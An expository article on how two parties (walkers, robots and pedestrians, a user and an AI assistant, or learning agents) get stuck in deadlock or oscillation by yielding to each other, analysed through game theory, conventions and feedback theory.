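# Oscillation and deadlock when people and AI agents yield to each other

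## How two parties get stuck by yielding to each other

When two people meet head-on in a corridor, they occasionally both step to the same side and still block each other. Robots sharing a warehouse aisle can do this too, as can a person and a driverless car. It may also happen, less visibly, between a user and an AI assistant that adjusts to what it infers the user wants. In all these cases, each party is trying to make way, and both would have done better if one of them had carried on.

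Ana and Ben are walking toward each other down the middle of a corridor with windows along one wall, doors along the other, and room for two people abreast. Both see the collision coming and, at about the same moment, move toward the windows. Each now finds the other straight ahead and makes the correction that would work if the other stayed put, which is a step toward the doors, so they are face to face again. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, calls this a reciprocal dance, in which two movers repeatedly choose incompatible actions although there is enough space to pass. On foot it is usually just a nuisance, but Johnson worries about cars, which cannot stop or swerve instantly, so the same repetition can end in a crash.

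After two or three rounds, Ana and Ben may both stop, each waiting to see which side the other will take, even though half the corridor is free. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) describes such an encounter ending with a hand gesture that shows the other person where to pass. Without a gesture, both may lose patience at the same moment, set off toward the same side, and start sidestepping again.

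In a mutual yielding failure, two parties make no progress because each tries to accommodate the other, although an outcome good for both exists. The parties are in a deadlock if both wait, and in an oscillation if both keep changing their action and the conflict returns each time. The reciprocal dance is an oscillation, in which two movers repeatedly step to the same side, and the shared stop that followed it is a deadlock. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) use the term "mutual hesitation" for both in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*. They apply it when two walkers wrongly anticipate each other's passing side, and they count shared stalls as well as side-switching.

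The word deadlock comes from computing, where it is usually paired with livelock, which means activity without progress. Oracle's tutorial for the programming language Java explains livelock with the same corridor. Two men called Alphonse and Gaston each step aside for the other, find that they have picked the same side, both switch, and are still in each other's way. They represent two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, which stay active but only respond to each other. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes two storage machines that head for the same shelf, detect the coming collision, and both retreat to yield. If they go on like this, both stay in motion and neither reaches the shelf. Müller also distinguishes oscillation from livelock in general, since agents can be busy and unproductive without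 ever returning to an earlier state. Two walkers with only two sides to choose from can hardly avoid returning to one.

Programmers have used the word "livelock" loosely for several different faults. In *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress*, Ho, Smith and Hand (2005) proposed grouping deadlock and livelock as "standstill", the absence of forward progress, and pointed out that what counts as progress depends on what a system is for. For example, Ana and Ben move briskly during their dance in the corridor, and only someone who knows they want to get past each other can tell that anything is wrong.

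### What has to be in place

Yielding causes this problem only under certain conditions, one of which is that the two parties' goals are compatible. Ana and Ben want to reach opposite ends of the corridor, and both can do so if she takes the window side and he takes the door side, or the reverse. Neither has a strong preference between the two arrangements.

Their actions must also differ. At a narrow doorway one person has to go and the other has to wait; in the corridor they have to take opposite sides. This is where similarity hurts. Two considerate people with the same view of the same problem tend to arrive at the same answer, and here the same answer is the wrong one. (Game theorists would say that there are two good equilibria and nothing in the payoffs to choose between them.)

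Siebinga's simulations show that two pedestrians are more likely to get stuck yielding to each other when they are alike in position and risk tolerance. Each simulated pedestrian planned its own path, continually predicted the other's, and changed its plan whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold. Siebinga counted an encounter as a dance when both walkers changed strategy at least twice. This happened in 6 out of 100 encounters between identical walkers on the centre line. It never happened when they started ten centimetres off centre, on opposite sides, or when one had a lower tolerance for risk. With different risk tolerances, the more cautious walker usually moved aside first, and the other sometimes kept straight on.

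Two people get stuck only when they choose at nearly the same time. If Ana moves early and clearly, Ben sees it and takes the side she has left free. They get stuck because each needs time to react to the other's move. Warren, a researcher, told Euronews (2018) that two people who happen to move the same way, and then happen to switch together, are "locked in this oscillation". Fajen, another researcher, added that walkers can change direction only at intervals, so one may see the other's sidestep and be unable to respond right away.

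The window seems to be roughly half a second. Siebinga assumes that a walker needs about that long to register a change in the other's movement. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking* (Honma, Koyama and Kawamura, 2015), pairs of students walked toward each other. In the trials where someone first went the wrong way, the two sideways movements began about half a second apart on average. Sato and colleagues note that a large difference in timing can make one walker the leader and the other the follower. Deadlock depends less on timing, because a wait lasts. Ben can start waiting well after Ana did, as long as she is still waiting.

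Finally, the two parties must have no settled rule about who goes first or who takes which side. Honma and colleagues told walkers beforehand which way to go in half of their trials. There were no false starts in those trials, but they occurred about a fifth of the time in the others. A convention, meaning a shared expectation about who does what, can also prevent false starts, without an experimenter giving instructions. "Keep right" works because two people who face each other and both obey it end up on opposite sides of the corridor.

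Conflicting expectations about which side to pass on may be worse than having none. In Siebinga's simulation, 6 in 100 encounters became dances when the walkers had no expectation, 3 when they had the same one, and 26 when theirs were opposed. The fall from 6 to 3 is too small to support a conclusion, but the rise to 26 is hard to attribute to chance. Siebinga could not check the model against real dances because the existing recordings of pedestrians contain no reported examples.

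A slight offset, a difference in caution, a head start and a rule all make two similarly placed parties act differently, which is called symmetry breaking. It is common in everyday encounters, and even in a laboratory corridor that removes much of it, Sato and colleagues recorded mutual hesitation in fewer than one trial in ten. When the conditions for getting stuck are present, whether it happens is still partly luck.

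### Standstills with other causes

Two drivers blocking each other over the last parking space are also stuck, but their interests conflict because only one of them can have it. A little more generosity from either driver would end the stand-off. More generosity would prolong Ana and Ben's, while a little selfishness from one of them would let both through. Many real cases are mixed. Two drivers at a junction may each want to go first but still prefer going second to waiting there, so their interests are mostly shared but conflict slightly.

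A machine that has broken down can look exactly like one that is yielding, but only the yielding machine will move off if the person in front of it leaves. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, wrote in The Conversation that the self-driving cars in his group's recordings most often responded to unusual situations by simply stopping on the road. A car that stops because its software has found no better action is not yielding to anyone, and it doesn't stay stopped because others are yielding to it.

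Computing textbooks describe another kind of deadlock, the resource deadlock, which Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) set out in *System Deadlocks*. For example, one task holds the printer and waits for the disk, while another holds the disk and waits for the printer. Müller restates the paper's four conditions: tasks claim exclusive control of what they need, they keep what they hold while they wait for more, nothing can take it from them before they finish, and they form a circle in which each waits for something the next one holds. No task in the circle yields, and the deadlock ends if one releases what it holds. Ana and Ben have the reverse problem, because nobody holds the free half of the corridor and both decline to take it.

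If software detects a resource deadlock and makes both tasks back off and try again, they may keep colliding, which turns the deadlock into a livelock. The usual remedy is to make only one of them back off. Resource deadlock and deadlock from yielding are similar enough that one story can illustrate both. In *Deadlock*, a page of the Java tutorial, Alphonse and Gaston follow a rule of courtesy that each must stay bowed until the other has had a chance to return the bow. They bow to each other at the same moment, so neither can rise. As a story about manners, this is a yielding failure, but in the program it illustrates, two threads block forever, each waiting for the other.

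### A stopped robot

Ana and Ben can each tell that the other is trying to get past, but machines are often harder to read. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stops directly in the path of two separate groups of passengers near each other, a couple and a mother with a child. The passengers stop as well. For a few seconds nothing happens, and it is unclear what the robot is doing.

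When a robot pauses, a passenger may think it is giving way and naturally walk on in front of it. If the robot was not giving way and then drives off, both move into the same space, both stop, and the encounter starts over.

Another passenger may think the robot is stuck and, seeing no point in waiting for it, go round it or try to help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of people's encounters with a robot in the city, passers-by could look through a peephole in the robot and read a message saying it was uncertain. In 27 of the 29 cases in which people stepped in to help, they had read the message first, and four people physically cleared the path ahead. Such help suits a stuck robot, but a robot that has stopped because someone is standing close to it will stay stopped for as long as the helper stays near.

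The couple could also think the robot is waiting for someone else, such as the mother and child. They would then stay where they are until the mother and child have passed. If the robot is in fact waiting for the couple, the result is a deadlock in which everyone is willing to let the others go.

At the airport, both groups set off around the robot, one on each side, and almost immediately the robot started moving into the mother and child's new path. The mother had to pull the child along almost at a run to get clear. Brown and colleagues conclude that the robot's stop had not been a yield. Video cannot establish what the passengers believed, but their hurry makes it plain that they had not expected the robot to move then.

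A misread yield is an accommodating move that the other party takes for something else, or some other move that the other party takes for accommodation. It can cause a mutual yielding failure between parties who would otherwise have coordinated. It can also prolong one, because a restart may be as hard to read as the stop before it. According to Brown and colleagues, pedestrians mostly avoid this by adjusting their direction and speed early and continually, which keeps them out of the other person's way and lets that person see what to expect. An abrupt halt carries much less information. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that wait a long time at a four-way junction, start at the same moment as another car and stop again, leaving the other drivers unsure whether they are going. Hannah Pelikan, his co-author on the airport study,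 warns there that stopping is not always the safe option, because human interaction has no "time-out mode" and people treat the stop as a move and respond to it.

### Yielding over preferences

The same conditions can arise outside a corridor. Suppose that a user and an AI assistant are writing a document together, the user's half in British spelling and the assistant's in American. Either spelling would do, as long as the whole document matches. The user assumes that American spelling is wanted and converts the British half, while the assistant infers from the user's pages that British is wanted and converts the American half. The two halves still do not match, and if both sides correct again, they are oscillating. They deadlock if the user asks for whatever the assistant thinks best and the assistant asks what the user would like. Kim, Zwebner and colleagues (2023), in *You Must Have a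 Preference*, studied something similar between people making joint choices, such as a restaurant or a film, in which one person says something like "I'm fine with any option". They found that the other person then picks something they like less and enjoys it less, and that the one who claimed to have no preference does not expect this. That study involved only people, and the result was a poorer choice rather than a standstill. There is much less direct evidence for assistants than for walking and driving.

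## Game theory: why two considerate parties can both wait

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. To describe Ana and Ben's corridor as a game, we need only the actions each can take and each person's payoff for each result, which is a number for how much they like that result. Experimenters have used such games to study people facing vehicles and, more recently, language models facing each other.

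In the corridor, Ana and Ben each pick the window side or the door side. If they pick different sides, they pass and each gets 1. If they pick the same side, they block each other and each gets 0. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben: window side | Ben: door side |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: window side | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ana: door side | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two parties meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. Suppose that if one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1, because arriving a moment later is a small loss. If both wait, neither gets through and each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −5.

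| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes | -5, -5 | 2, 1 |
| Ana waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each person has done as well as possible, given what the other did. Lewis explains in his philosophical study *Convention* (1969) that nobody in an equilibrium regrets their own choice after learning how the others chose. The corridor has two equilibria, with Ana by the windows and Ben by the doors or the other way round. The doorway also has two, in which one of them goes and the other waits.

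Both waiting is not an equilibrium. If Ana knew that Ben was going to stand there, she would go. A deadlock at the doorway therefore lasts only as long as each person expects the other to move. (In the game of Chicken, a better-known relative, both giving way is not an equilibrium either. The difference is that there it is a tolerable draw, better than giving way alone, whereas at the doorway it is worse.)

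Each game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both people choose at random, with odds that make the other indifferent between the two actions. In the corridor the odds are even, so the two block each other half the time.

### What consideration changes

This example uses made-up payoffs and is not a published result. Let p be the chance that Ben goes. If Ana goes, she gets -5 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 - p, which averages 2 - 7p. If she waits, she gets 1 if Ben goes and 0 if he doesn't, which averages p. She has reason to choose at random only if the two averages are equal, which happens when p is 1/4. The same holds for Ben, so when both choose at random, each goes with probability 1/4. Both wait in 9 encounters out of 16, or 56%, and they collide in 1 out of 16, or 6.3%.

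Now make them considerate. Each puts a weight w on the other's payoff and 1 - w on their own, so that w = 0 means caring only about oneself and w = 1 means caring only about the other person. Going while Ben waits is now worth 2(1 - w) + w to Ana, or 2 - w. Waiting while Ben goes is worth (1 - w) + 2w, or 1 + w. The other two results stay at 0 and -5, because both people fare the same in them. Ana is indifferent when

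-5p + (2 - w)(1 - p) = (1 + w)p,

which gives p = (2 - w)/8.

| Weight on the other person | Each goes | Both wait | One goes, one waits | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 25% | 56% | 38% | 6.3% |
| w = 0.5 | 19% | 66% | 30% | 3.5% |
| w = 1 | 12.5% | 77% | 22% | 1.6% |

Consideration cuts collisions by three quarters, but it also makes stalling worse, and the two effects nearly cancel. Under the payoffs in the original table, each person averages 0.25 per encounter when both are selfish, 0.28 when both weigh both people's payoffs equally, and 0.25 when both are selfless. If they knew who should go first and took turns going first, they would average 1.5.

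Consideration doesn't solve the problem because it changes how much Ana likes each result but not her best reply. Whatever the value of w, she does better to go if Ben waits and to wait if Ben goes. Both good equilibria therefore remain, and w affects which one each person prefers without determining which one they reach. When w is below one half, each prefers to go first, and when it is above one half, each prefers that the other go first, so they disagree in both cases. At exactly one half, neither has a preference, but they still don't know who should go first.

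The percentages depend on the payoffs, and a mixed equilibrium describes strangers who have no information about what the other will do. It may not last once people gain experience. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) describes it as a fundamental result that, under many kinds of learning, the mixed equilibrium is unstable in games where people often do best by copying each other. At a doorway, the outcome depends largely on whether people can tell their positions apart. If they can't, learning pushes the mix back toward equilibrium. In the selfish case, when more than a quarter of people go, waiting gives better results and more of them learn to wait, and when fewer go, more of them learn to go. If they can see that one of them is coming out of the room and the other is going in, they can learn to let people out first instead of guessing.

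### Replying together, replying in turn

Suppose Ana and Ben are both on the window side, and each makes the best reply to where the other is standing. If they reply at the same moment, both move to the door side, then both move back, and they keep switching indefinitely. At the doorway, they follow the same procedure and both wait, then both start forward, then both wait again. But if Ben holds still while Ana replies, this change in timing solves the problem in one move, without either person being any kinder or cleverer.

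Players who choose best replies in this way oscillate because each assumes that the other will repeat their last move. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that the players know this assumption is false, since each knows that the other is also adjusting. But a more sophisticated assumption can do just as badly. Ana can see that Ben has a reason to switch, so she expects him to switch and stays where she is. Ben reasons the same way about her. Neither moves, so they are deadlocked, and each can make the same forecast in the next round. Goyal and Janssen show that this can continue indefinitely without either player making a forecast that must be called irrational.

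Something has to break the symmetry between two people who follow the same fixed rule, and the simplest option is chance. If both toss a coin to choose a side in every round, each round has a one-in-two chance of failing, and they need two rounds on average, including the successful one. After five rounds, 1 pair in 32 (about 3%) is still stuck, and after ten, 1 in 1,024.

Chance resolves the standoff more slowly at the doorway, where the odds favor waiting. If the pairs in the worked example drew again each round with the same odds, neither party would have moved after five rounds in 6% of the selfish pairs and 26% of the wholly selfless pairs.

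Players who randomise also need a rule for when to stop. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out the best way to play a repeated coordination game when both players want the same thing. With two options, the players choose at random until their choices fit, then either keep repeating those choices or alternate in a fixed pattern.

Coordinating can be easier with three options than with two. Suppose Ana and Ben want to have lunch together at one of three cafés, none of which stands out. They can't discuss it beforehand, but each hears afterwards where the other went. On the first day each picks at random. If they pick different cafés, only one remains that neither has tried, and both can see that, so they are certain to meet there on the second day. On average, this takes 1.67 days. With only two cafés the average is 2 days, because a failed first day leaves no untried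 café.

The weakness appears after the first success with two options. Repeating and alternating then work equally well, provided both people do the same. Ana may go back to the café where they met while Ben, just as sensibly, goes to the other one. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players need a prior convention about how to continue, so they still have to coordinate on the convention itself.

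People don't necessarily find the best rule even when there is only one. In the laboratory study *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, players learned optimally when the task was undemanding and they had little information, but irrelevant information and complexity both hindered learning. Switching may also lower a player's payoff. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey model two players looking for compatible platforms when even a compatible pair sometimes fails. The players stay with their current platforms while they are optimistic enough that the two are compatible. Once they are not, they switch at random, and they do so less often when switching costs are higher.

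### Thinking one step further

Thinking harder about each other may not help two people get through more often, because no information passes between them while they think. In Lewis's account, Ana tries to work out what Ben will do by reproducing his reasoning, which includes his attempt to reproduce hers. Lewis describes people in this position as "windowless monads doing our best to mirror each other".

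*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys a simple model economists use to describe how many steps people take when reasoning about each other's choices. A level-0 player acts on naive impulse. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In experiments, most people seem to reason between one and three steps.

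Suppose that at the doorway a level-0 reasoner just goes. A level-1 reasoner expects that and waits. A level-2 reasoner expects the other person to wait, and goes, while a level-3 reasoner expects the other person to go, and waits. Two level-1 reasoners therefore both wait, and two level-2 reasoners collide, but a level-1 and a level-2 reasoner get through without trouble. It doesn't help if both people think one step further, because a stall then becomes a collision or the reverse. A level-1 and a level-3 reasoner also both wait, because two people get through only when their depths differ by an odd number.

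People who reason to different depths can still coordinate fairly well. If half of them reason to an odd level and half to an even one, half of their encounters succeed, compared with 38% in the selfish mixed equilibrium. Crawford and colleagues use the same idea to explain experiments in which people decided separately whether to enter a market with limited room. The players coordinated better than the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts, apparently because they reasoned to different depths.

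A weakness of the model is level 0, where researchers have to guess what a naive person does. They usually assume a random choice. With the payoffs above, a level-1 player facing someone who goes half the time averages -1.5 by going and 0.5 by waiting, so level 1 waits and the rest of the sequence is unchanged. If the naive person waits instead, level 1 goes and every later level reverses too. Predictions about who waits therefore depend on the guess about level 0, but two players at the same level clash either way.

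Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, tested whether people coordinate better when they believe they differ in depth of reasoning. Subjects took a test of strategic sophistication and received a label, high or low, based on their scores. Pairs then played a game in which both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. Each player's favourite was worth 51 or 70 points to them, and the alternative was worth 50. Pairs with different labels coordinated more than pairs with the same label, usually on the low scorer's favourite. Low scorers played much the same against everyone, while high scorers gave way more often to low scorers than to each other. The theory predicts this because someone who expects to out-think the other player can respond to wherever that player's reasoning stops.

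So looking like the simpler thinker can be an advantage, although not always. When the researchers changed the payoffs for failing to meet, their theory predicted an advantage for the high scorers instead, and the results were consistent with that too. For the mechanism to work, the two people have to agree on who is the deeper thinker, even if they are wrong. If two people at a doorway each take the other for the simpler one and expect that person to barge ahead, both will wait.

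### Focal points

People can also coordinate using cues outside the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched an unseen partner. Heads got 36 votes and tails 6. Two people drawn from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin. When asked where to meet someone in New York without any prior arrangement, a majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Each person expects the other to expect it, often just because it is conspicuous.

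Schelling described the sample as unscientific, but the effect is large, and it survived a mild conflict of interest. In another version, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Most players still chose heads, including 16 of the 22 it favoured and 15 of the 22 it didn't. Paired at random, they would match 58% of the time. Schelling points out that if every player had gone for the $3, nobody would have matched. The same would have happened if every player had tried to give the other person the $3.

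Crawford and colleagues report that, in later experiments, even slight differences in payoff interfered with people's use of conspicuous labels to coordinate. A focal point also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

### Conventions

When people face the same problem again, they can look to what worked before. Lewis's example is a phone call that drops. One person has to call back while the other waits, because if both call they get a busy signal, and if both wait they stay disconnected. Two people at a doorway have the same problem, except that bumping into each other is worse than a busy signal. If the original caller called back last time, both may expect the original caller to do so this time.

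A rule can give two people the same instruction and still have them do different things. If two people walking toward each other in a corridor both keep right, they take opposite sides and can pass. They could also pass if both kept left, but not if one kept left and the other kept right. Lewis argues that whether two people are doing "the same thing" depends only on how their actions are described, so what matters is that the actions form an equilibrium.

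Lewis calls such a regularity a convention when nearly everyone in some group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers that everyone follow it as long as nearly everyone else does. There must also be another regularity that would have served in its place, and all of this must be common knowledge. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

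A precedent may not settle the next case, though. Suppose Ana phoned Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and she called back. Today Ben phones Ana and the line drops. If Ben thinks the rule is "Ana calls back" and Ana thinks it is "the original caller calls back", both wait, even though both rules fit what happened yesterday. Lewis thinks a longer history usually helps, because once each person has been the original caller, only one of the two rules fits every case.

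Conventions can form without anyone intending them. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled a population whose members meet repeatedly in different pairs. Each member makes the best reply to an incomplete record of what others have done, without needing to reason about anyone else's reasoning, and occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose that by accident a few more people have lately kept right than left. Those who happen to see that record keep right too, which adds to the majority, until almost everyone keeps right. Only an unusual run of mistakes could then undo the convention. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one of the coordinated equilibria.

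Keeping left and keeping right work equally well, so separate populations may settle on different customs. If Ana, who keeps right, meets Ben, who keeps left, they end up on the same side of the corridor. If each then politely adopts the other's custom, Ana moves to her left and Ben to his right, and they are on the same side again. Siebinga's simulated walkers got stuck most often when their expectations were opposed in this way.

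Some philosophers doubt that a precedent gives anyone a reason to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Margaret Gilbert's objection that Ana has no reason to choose an option just because it stands out, unless she can assume that Ben will choose it, and he is in the same position. Goyal and Janssen accept a version of this and argue that some conventions must already exist before rational people can learn new ones. People do manage to keep to one side of a corridor, but the objection means that they can't arrive at such conventions by rationality alone. Two newly built machines with no shared history could not count on having whatever else is needed.

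### Roles, signals and talk

A rule can also assign actions by position. In an example from the economist Robert Sugden, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, two people want the same object, and whoever already has it insists while the other gives way. At a doorway, the rule might be that whoever got there first goes first. This works if both can tell who was first. If they arrive together, or if each generously judges that the other was slightly ahead, both wait.

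A shared signal does not depend on who arrived first. The encyclopedia gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If they randomise separately, as in the mixed equilibrium, each gets an average payoff of 2/3. If both follow the same coin toss, each averages 3/2. At the doorway, a shared coin would raise the average from 0.25 to 1.5. A traffic light does much the same with a timer. But a signal only works if both people see it and each believes the other has seen it.

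Announcing one's intention works too, and Schelling noticed that it works best when the other person can't answer. Two parachutists land in unknown country and have to find each other. If one of them can radio that he will wait where he is and that his receiver is broken, the other has to walk to him. In one version of Schelling's map problem, only one player knew where the other was. Most of the players without this information stayed where they were, and nearly all of those with it walked the whole way. The arrangement fails if both receivers are broken and both parachutists announce that they will wait.

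Lo (2007) notes in *Language and Coordination Games* that letting players talk before a game does not make coordination the only possible outcome. The economist Joseph Farrell held that people should believe a statement if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Robert Aumann added the test that the speaker should want the listener to believe the statement only if it is true. Ana's "I'll wait" passes both tests. If Ben believes her, he will go, and waiting is then her best reply. If she secretly meant to go, she would not want him to believe her, because they would collide.

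But Ben can say "I'll wait" at the same moment and mean it too. Their announcements then conflict just as their movements did, and they have to decide who will take theirs back.

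## Feedback theory: what happens when both sides correct the same mismatch

At a doorway or in a corridor, Ana and Ben each choose between two actions, but many adjustments are a matter of degree. Suppose they are writing alternate chapters of a handbook that should read as if one person wrote it. Ana's sentences average 10 words and Ben's average 20. Neither minds what the average is, as long as it is the same throughout. Each week, they read each other's latest chapters and revise their own at the same time.

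Feedback theory, which engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots, deals with corrections like these. Let Ana remove a share a of the gap each week and Ben a share b. Engineers call such a share a gain, so a and b are correction gains. If the gap is g, she lengthens her sentences by ag and he shortens his by bg, and the next gap is

(1 - a - b) × g.

| Ana and Ben each remove | a + b | Gap in successive weeks, in words |
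|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| a quarter of it | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| half of it | 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| three quarters of it | 1.5 | 10, -5, 2.5, -1.25 |
| all of it | 2 | 10, -10, 10, -10 |
| 1.1 times the gap | 2.2 | 10, -12, 14.4, -17.3 |

A negative gap means that Ana's sentences are now the longer ones. The gap shrinks smoothly when a + b is below 1 and closes in one step when it is exactly 1. Between 1 and 2, the pair overshoot every week, but by less each time. At 2, they overshoot by the same amount every week, so the gap never closes, and above 2 it grows.

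When both adapt fully, they swap positions. Ana rewrites her chapters to Ben's 20 words, Ben rewrites his to her 10, and the following week they swap back. Each revision would have closed the gap if the other person had left their own chapters alone. This is an oscillation. The top row of the table, in which each leaves the matter to the other, is a deadlock. In both cases the gap stays at 10 words.

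The gap can grow only if at least one person corrects for more than the whole gap, perhaps by overestimating it. The pair also settles if only one of them holds back. If Ben corrects for the full gap each week and Ana corrects for half of it, the gap halves and changes sign every week.

The sum of the shares determines whether Ana and Ben settle, and their ratio determines where. If she removes 0.6 of the gap each week and he removes 0.2, she makes three quarters of the total movement and they end at 17.5 words. Atay (2016), in *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes*, proves more generally that the final value for any number of parties is a weighted average of their starting positions.

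### When new mismatches keep arriving

Musicians have to keep correcting, because every note brings a new error. Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization*, assume that each player shortens or lengthens the time to the next note by some proportion, called the gain, of the gap between the last notes. Researchers also use this model for pairs of people tapping in time. In the model, two players stay together only if their gains add up to between 0 and 2, and the variance in the gap is smallest when they add up to 1. Totals of 0.5 and 1.5 both give a third more variance. At 0.5, the players correct too little, so old errors pile up.

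In a group of N players with equal gains, each player's gain toward each of the others must stay below 2/N, and the best value is 1/N, or 0.25 in a quartet. Wing and colleagues recorded two professional quartets playing 48 notes of Haydn fifteen times, with unrehearsed timing variations. The average gain was close to 0.25 in both. In one quartet, the first violinist adjusted less to the others than they did to her, while in the other the players adjusted about equally. Two quartets are a small sample, but they suggest that skilled people can find a good total gain and divide it in more than one way.

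A pair is the worst case for full adaptation. If two players each moved all the way to the other's position, they would swap places indefinitely. If four players each moved all the way to the average of the other three, each would land on the opposite side of the group's average at a third of the previous distance, and they would soon settle.

### Reacting to old information

Now suppose that the chapters Ana and Ben read are a week out of date. Each week they correct the gap as it was a week earlier, so

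next gap = current gap - (a + b) × previous gap.

When each side removes half the gap, which used to close it at once, the gap now keeps oscillating. Starting from two weeks with a gap of 10, the sequence runs 10, 10, 0, -10, -10, 0, 10, 10, and then repeats. When the gap reaches 0, both sides are still responding to the 10 they have just read about, so their corrections push it to -10.

To find the limits, suppose the gap is multiplied by the same number z every week. Then z² = z - (a + b), which gives

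z = (1 ± √(1 - 4(a + b))) / 2.

If a + b is at most 1/4, z is a real number between 0 and 1 and the gap can shrink smoothly. Above 1/4, the number under the square root is negative, so the gap swings from one side to the other. The swings change in size by a factor of √(a + b) per week, so they die away if a + b is below 1, stay the same size if it is 1, and grow if it is above 1. Instead of just swapping positions, two people who adapt fully now have swings that grow by about 41% a week.

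With a delay, full correction fails even when only one person adapts. If Ben never changes his chapters and Ana removes the whole of a week-old gap each week, a + b is 1 and she swings back and forth past his position forever. People overshoot in the same way when they adjust the temperature of a shower that responds slowly.

| Delay, in steps | No overshoot up to a + b = | Settles if a + b is below |
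|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

With a delay of k steps, the largest total that avoids overshoot is k^k/(k+1)^(k+1). The middle column follows this formula, which Berezansky and Braverman (2009) restate in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*.

When the parties correct continuously instead of in steps, the outcome depends on their combined rate of correction multiplied by the delay. By Atay's theorem, two parties with equal rates settle only if this product is below π/2, or about 1.57. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) finds the same limit for a machine-learning program that works from outdated error measurements, and that overshoot begins at 1/e, or about 0.37. Doubling the delay therefore halves the highest safe rate, so eager adaptation is riskier when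 perception is slow. With the half-second lag that Siebinga assumed for walkers, two people matching each other's pace would have to keep their combined rate below 0.74 per second to avoid overshoot, and below 3.1 per second to settle at all.

Which information is late also matters. In the cases above, Ana compares old versions of both her chapters and Ben's. She might instead compare Ben's old chapters with her own current ones. Atay shows that in the continuous model the parties then always reach agreement, however long the delay. In the weekly version, two people who each remove half of the gap measured this way still overshoot, but the swings die out. So it helps a good deal if each person keeps track of the corrections they have made that the other has not yet seen.

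### How passing differs from matching

In a corridor, both sides are trying to widen the sideways gap between them, not close it, because they collide if it is zero. They know roughly how far to move but not which way, unlike in the handbook case, where both know the direction and can go wrong only by moving too far or not far enough.

Halving the correction therefore doesn't stop two people from repeatedly sidestepping into each other's way. If two walkers who meet head-on each take half a step toward the same wall, they are still face to face. Robots that each make half of an avoidance manoeuvre also need to choose compatible directions. A small initial offset helps two walkers pass because it gives each a direction to move in, but for two people trying to match each other, the offset is a gap they need to close.

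Half-corrections also fail when there are only two options, even if the aim is to match. A chapter half in British spelling and half in American is still inconsistent. The nearest equivalent to a half-correction is for each writer to toss a coin to decide whether to switch, as in the corridor.

Other parts of the theory do apply in a corridor. Late information prolongs the trouble, and the trouble ends when one party stops adjusting, provided the other can see this and has time to respond.

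### Two learners

Parties can also adjust their policies, meaning their rules for what to do in each situation. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on training several AI agents together, gives an example with the same structure as the doorway. Two agents share a reward of 2 if one goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait and -1 if both go. Suppose each currently waits more than 60% of the time. Each then does best by always going if the other doesn't change. If both update at once, they collide every time, which is the worst result. If one updates first, the other does best by waiting, and they get the reward of 2.

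With more agents, the errors can grow. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three agents estimate a hidden number from noisy readings and are scored on how close the average of their estimates is to it. Each agent multiplies its reading by a weight, and the best common weight is about 0.86. If all the weights start at 0, each agent's best reply is a weight of 2, to make up for two partners who contribute nothing. All three switch to 2 at once and overshoot, so the next best replies are -0.67 and then 2.89. The distance from the best weight grows by a third in every round. If the agents update one at a time, their weights settle.

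In *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) model a patient and a rehabilitation robot as two learners adapting to each other. They report that in their earlier work, oscillation was more likely when both learners updated at the same time than when they took turns.

In *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) analysed games in which players can learn at different rates. Each player repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction improves its own outcome, given what the others are doing now, and the size of the step depends on its learning rate. They found that unequal rates change how quickly the players converge and which starting points lead to a given equilibrium. Unequal rates also bend the path toward outcomes that are better for the slower player,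 and the researchers suggest that learning more slowly is an advantage.

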